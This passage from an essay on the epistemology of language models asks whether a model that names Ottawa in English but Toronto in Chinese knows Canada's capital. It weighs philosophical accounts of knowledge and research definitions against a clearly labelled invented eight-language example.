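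The claim that a model knows a fact in English must predict more than the answers already collected, which is also the reply to Norby's objection to fragments. A model that knows Canada's capital when asked in English should also pass other tests in English, such as using "Ottawa" in its plans and getting other capitals right by the same method. If a model has answered only one quiz question, we can report only whether it answered correctly.

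A more serious difficulty is that people don't usually gain and lose knowledge as the question changes. Elga and Rayo imagine telling someone who hasn't yet heard their puzzle that "dreamt" is an English word ending in "MT". The listener might well think, "I knew that already", although they might have struggled to find the word themselves. We ordinarily say that people know things even when they can't bring them to mind for a particular purpose. That is a reason to say simply that the model knows the capital and has trouble using this knowledge in Chinese, especially if the trouble is a conversion failure.

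It is less natural to say this when the model has contrary information in Chinese. Elga and Rayo describe a human case of this kind. To turn a bicycle to the right, you typically start by steering left. Competent cyclists use this information whenever they turn, but most will say the opposite when they explain how to ride. We would say that they know how to turn, but we would hesitate to say they know that you steer left first. Elga and Rayo suggest that the difference between knowing how and knowing that may be a difference in the kinds of action for which the information is available.

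The comparison with cyclists gives only limited support to the view that the model merely knows how to answer English questions about Canada. Most cyclists can't state the fact about steering left or reason from it. A model that passed the further tests could state in English that Ottawa is the capital and reason from that, so it would have a better claim to know this fact than most cyclists have to know about steering left.

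### Knowledge without belief

On the in-between account, the model is in between believing and not believing that Ottawa is the capital of Canada. Hofweber and colleagues call it almost universally accepted that knowing something requires believing it. If so, the model doesn't clearly know that Ottawa is the capital either.

Schwitzgebel rejects the premise that knowing something requires believing it. He describes Ben, who reads an email saying that the bridge on his way to work will be closed for a month, but still drives towards it the next day and the day after. Schwitzgebel thinks Ben is in between believing and not believing that the bridge is closed. But if Ben's wife said to him, "You know the bridge is closed", Schwitzgebel thinks she would be right. In his view, knowledge is a capacity and belief is a tendency, and someone can have the capacity without the tendency.

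Schwitzgebel admits that Ben could just as naturally say he forgot, which seems to count against his knowing. He also mentions research with Blake Myers-Schulz confirming that other people share some of his intuitions about such cases. This helps show that he isn't using "know" oddly, but it doesn't settle whether Ben knows, because Ben's wife may only mean that Ben has been told and ought to have remembered.

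Lewis also allows knowledge without belief. His example, for which he cites a 1966 paper by Colin Radford among others, is a timid student who knows the answer but has no confidence in it, and so doesn't believe it. One could object that the student believes it weakly, or that an answer given without confidence is just a good guess. The second objection seems wrong if the student once learned the answer and gives it whenever asked, because then the answer isn't right by luck.

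A model that answers "Ottawa" in Chinese but adds that it isn't sure resembles the student. A model that answers "Toronto" in Chinese, but corrects itself when told to translate the question first, is more like Ben. If knowledge is a capacity, both models may know that Ottawa is Canada's capital.

But how much help can a capacity need before it stops counting as knowledge? Ben only has to see the bridge, but some models need more help. Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing Without Naming*, gave six open-weight models definitions in English and Chinese and asked for the words. Given a definition of "unilateralism", one Qwen model answered "isolationism" 21 times out of 21, yet it chose the right word from four options in every order the researchers tried. It also produced "unilateralism" in all 20 attempts when told that the word began with "u", but never without the letter or with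 a wrong one.

When models had failed to produce an English word in 21 attempts, giving them the right first letter raised their success rate by 50 percentage points compared with trying again. In Chinese, where the cue was the first character and the words were harder, the gain was 30 points. The cues almost never led models to make up words. Still, Xia and colleagues can't tell whether the models retrieved a word they already had or searched for one that fitted both the cue and the definition. A first letter also gives away part of the answer, which a request to translate doesn't, so we should be slower to credit a model with knowledge when it needs the letter.

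Asking the model whether it knows is a poor substitute for these tests. When models could report that a word was on the tip of their tongue, their reports didn't show which of the words they failed to produce they could still recognize. Their stated confidence distinguished successful from failed naming no better than chance.

### A fact in eight languages

The figures in this example are invented. Researchers ask a model for the capital of Canada 20 times in each of eight languages, varying the wording. Assume further tests have ruled out luck wherever the model usually answers correctly.

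| Language | "Ottawa" in 20 attempts | 95% interval for the true rate | Other answers | Share of users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 20 | 83–100% | None | 20% |
| French | 19 | 75–100% | "Montreal" | 5% |
| German | 19 | 75–100% | "Toronto" | 5% |
| Spanish | 18 | 68–99% | "Toronto" | 5% |
| Portuguese | 17 | 62–97% | "Toronto" | 5% |
| Hindi | 9 | 23–68% | Several cities | 15% |
| Korean | 4 | 6–44% | "I don't know" | 10% |
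| Chinese | 1 | 0–25% | "Toronto" | 35% |

A language passes if its whole interval lies above 50%. The first five languages pass, and whether we say the model knows the fact depends on how we treat the other three.

| Rule | Does the model know the capital? |
|---|---|
| Any language is enough | Yes, and English alone would do |
| Most languages must pass | Yes, because five of eight pass |
| Weighted by users | No, because only 40% of users write in a language that passes |
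| Every language must pass | No |
| Relative to the language | Yes in the first five, no in Hindi, Korean and Chinese |

The majority verdict depends on which languages are tested. If the researchers had left out German and Portuguese, only three of six languages would have passed, and the model would no longer have counted as knowing the fact. Weighting by users makes knowledge depend on who the users are, which is hard to accept. But it is a sensible way to measure how well the model serves its users, and more informative than a plain average. 67% of the answers in the table are right, but only 49% of the answers that users receive would be.

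The rule that any language is enough fits the view of knowledge as a capacity, and the example is consistent with the model having this capacity. But the 35% of users who write in Chinese can't predict from this rule what will happen when they ask. A verdict relative to the language lets them predict this, and it is also the verdict least affected by the choice of languages. Readers still need to know what "no" means in each language, because the model wavers in Hindi, mostly declines to answer in Korean, and says something false in Chinese.

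### Does "Toronto" undermine "Ottawa"?

The Chinese answer could show that the model's English answer is unreliable, and so that the model doesn't know the fact even in English. Lewis discusses a traveller in a region full of fake barns who happens to look at one of the few real ones. The traveller's belief that it is a barn is true but isn't knowledge, because the traveller could easily have been looking at a fake. If English were the only language in which a model got the fact about Canada right, being asked in English might be like happening to look at a real barn.

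Whether errors in one language count against knowledge in another depends on whether the model uses the same ability in both. The traveller judges every barn by the same eyesight, which can't tell real barns from fakes. Similarly, if a model used one method for all languages and usually got the wrong city, its success in English would look like luck. But if it recalls the fact reliably in English and uses a different, faulty method in Chinese, the Chinese errors are no more relevant than another person's would be. And if the model goes wrong only when putting "Ottawa" into Chinese, the error happens after recall and doesn't cast doubt on it. In the invented example, the model also passes in five languages, which makes luck less likely.

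The Chinese answer might also give a reason to doubt the English one, as it does for a person who doesn't know the capital. LLaMA2 got 81% of Wang and colleagues' questions right in English and 54% in Chinese. Suppose that its errors in the two languages were independent and that two wrong answers always differed. The answers would then differ on 1 − 0.81 × 0.54 = 56% of the questions, and the English one would be right and the Chinese one wrong on 0.81 × 0.46 = 37%. Someone who learned that the answers to a question differed should therefore lower their trust in the English answer from 81% to 0.37/0.56, or 66%. In practice the errors are unlikely to be independent, since some facts are harder than others in every language, but disagreement would still be a reason to trust the English answer less.

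A reason for us to doubt the answer isn't automatically a reason for the model, because when it answers in English, its prompt doesn't contain what it would have said in Chinese. Showing it the Chinese answer would give it a reason to doubt. On Lewis's view, evidence that draws attention to a possible error destroys the knowledge, at least temporarily. He uses this to answer a puzzle from Kripke. If you know something, any evidence against it must be misleading, so it seems that you could ignore all such evidence, which is absurd. Lewis replies that once the evidence arrives, you no longer know, so you aren't entitled to ignore it. By the same reasoning, a model that sees "Toronto" can't dismiss that answer by appealing to what it knew before. It would need independent support, such as recalling where Canada's parliament meets.

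Lewis also says that we may not ignore a possibility that the subject itself believes to a sufficient degree, so the Chinese answer could matter even if nobody mentions it. If the whole model is the subject, and it believes in Chinese that Toronto is the capital, then its evidence has to rule out Toronto before it can know that the capital is Ottawa. If we treat each compartment as its own subject, as Lewis suggests, the Chinese belief doesn't affect the English compartment.

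How strong a belief is "sufficient" may depend on what is at stake. Lewis says that when a mistake would be disastrous, even a low degree of belief in an alternative can make it relevant. So an isolated denial in Chinese might not matter for a quiz question about Canada but could matter a great deal for the maximum safe dose of a drug. For ordinary facts, it seems more reasonable to conclude that a denial in one language doesn't remove knowledge in another unless both answers depend on the same faulty method or the model is presented with the conflict.

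### How researchers define knowledge in models

Researchers who report what models know rarely discuss these questions, but the definitions they use imply answers to some of them. In *Defining Knowledge*, Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) adapt five definitions of knowledge from philosophy to language models. Under the strictest, knowledge is true belief, and a model believes a proposition only if it is confident of it, believes everything that follows from it, and believes nothing that implies it is false.

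One test used a small Llama 3 model and the proposition that platypuses are mammals. The model answered that platypuses are mammals and have fur, but also that mammals don't lay eggs and that platypuses do, which together imply that platypuses aren't mammals. By the strict definition, then, it didn't know that platypuses are mammals. It did know by a looser definition, which requires only that the belief usually lead to correct predictions on relevant matters. If a model believed in Chinese that Canada's capital is Toronto, the strict definition would imply that it doesn't know in any language that the capital is Ottawa. That definition assumes that the model has one unified set of beliefs.

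The other definitions require that the model can justify its answer, that it reached the answer only by aiming at truth, or that the fact is in its "knowledge bank". Fierro and colleagues advise against the knowledge-bank definition, which may amount to saying that a model knows whatever it states. They also surveyed 105 people, about half of them philosophers and just over a third computer scientists. The definition that requires aiming at truth was the most popular among philosophers; 62% of them agreed with it, as did 57% of computer scientists. The groups differed on defining knowledge as true belief, which 49% of philosophers opposed and 52% of computer scientists favoured. Only 11% of philosophers said that language models actually know things, compared with 34% of computer scientists. Models in 2024 were much weaker than today's, so those last two figures may well have changed.

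Most of the research that Fierro and colleagues reviewed uses a version of true belief that is far easier to satisfy. Researchers give the model a sentence with a gap, such as "The capital of Germany is", and count the fact as known if the model fills the gap correctly. Fierro and colleagues note that the model only has to succeed with one wording. If translations count as wordings, a correct answer in any one language is enough. This rule omits Lewis's requirement that the compartment that gives the correct answer should also know the fact.

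*Inside-Out* defines knowledge by ranking instead. For each question, researchers collect right and wrong answers, form every pair of one right and one wrong answer, and calculate

*K* = (pairs in which the right answer scores higher) / (all pairs).

The result depends on the scoring method. An external score uses only the probabilities the model gives to text, while an internal score can use its internal states. One question asked which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine that is also called the B58. Matching each of two right answers with each of four wrong ones gave eight pairs. When answers were scored by how likely the model was to write them, the right answer scored higher in three of the eight pairs (*K* = 3/8), and "BMW" was far ahead. When they were scored by how likely the model was to call them true when asked, *K* was 5/8. A probe that read the internal states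 ranked all eight pairs correctly.

The study covered about 1,700 questions and three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and drew 1,000 answers to each question. The probe found more knowledge than any external score for every model and type of fact, by 40% on average. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. In 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model did not produce it in any of the 1,000 answers.

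It's unclear whether the models knew those answers. The researchers trained the probe on other questions, so its information about these facts must have come from the model. But tracks in the snow, an example from Hofweber and colleagues, also carry information for anyone who can read them. A probe's reading supports a claim about knowledge only if the model can use the same information itself. The study also used one wording per question and didn't test related facts.

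The formal definition averages *K* over all wordings of a question, which could naturally include translations. If a probe ranked every pair correctly in five of eight languages and half the pairs correctly in the other three, the average would be (5 + 3 × 0.5)/8 = 0.81. The study's stricter measure, which requires every pair to be right for every wording, would be zero, so the same internal states would show a good deal of knowledge but not full knowledge.

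Calderon and colleagues say a model "encodes" a fact if it succeeds on at least one question about it, and "knows" the fact if it succeeds on every question. The distinction matters most for rare facts. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5% of facts from popular Wikipedia pages and 94.5% of those from obscure ones. Without reasoning, it knew 84.6% of the popular facts it had encoded and 63.3% of the obscure ones. Reasoning helped models with at most a fifth of the facts they hadn't encoded and with a much larger share of those they had, which suggests that most of the gains came from recall rather than lucky guesses.

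Their scoring method would need to change before anyone used it across languages. They divide the number of right answers by the total number of right and wrong answers, leaving out cases where the model doesn't attempt an answer. Such cases were rare in their data. But in the invented example, the model gave four right answers in Korean and otherwise said it didn't know, so it would score 4/4 and pass.

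The table extends each definition from wordings to languages and applies it to the invented example.

| Definition | Account it fits best | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| One right wording is enough | Compartments, with Lewis's rule relaxed | Knows |
| True belief with no conflicting beliefs | A unified model of belief | Doesn't know, if "Toronto" is a belief |
| "Encodes" in Calderon and colleagues' sense | One body of information with limited access | Probably encodes |
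| "Knows" in Calderon and colleagues' sense | A dispositional account with strict standards | Doesn't know |
| Ranking by a probe | Representationalism | Depends on the probe's readings in each language |

### How to word a test report

A report that says only "the model knows the capital of Canada" could mean any of these things. It should give the languages, the number of attempts and the model's wrong answers. For the invented example, it could read: "Asked in English, French, German, Spanish or Portuguese, the model named Ottawa in at least 17 of 20 attempts. In Hindi its answers varied, in Korean it usually answered that it didn't know, and in Chinese it named Toronto in 19 of 20 attempts."

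If the researchers have also tested other wordings, related questions and possible sources of luck, they can add that the model knows the capital when asked in the first five languages. If their only evidence is a probe, they should write that the probe ranked "Ottawa" first. The claim that the model has the fact but can't express it in Chinese needs more support, such as a repair or a prompt change that brings out the right answer without supplying any part of it.
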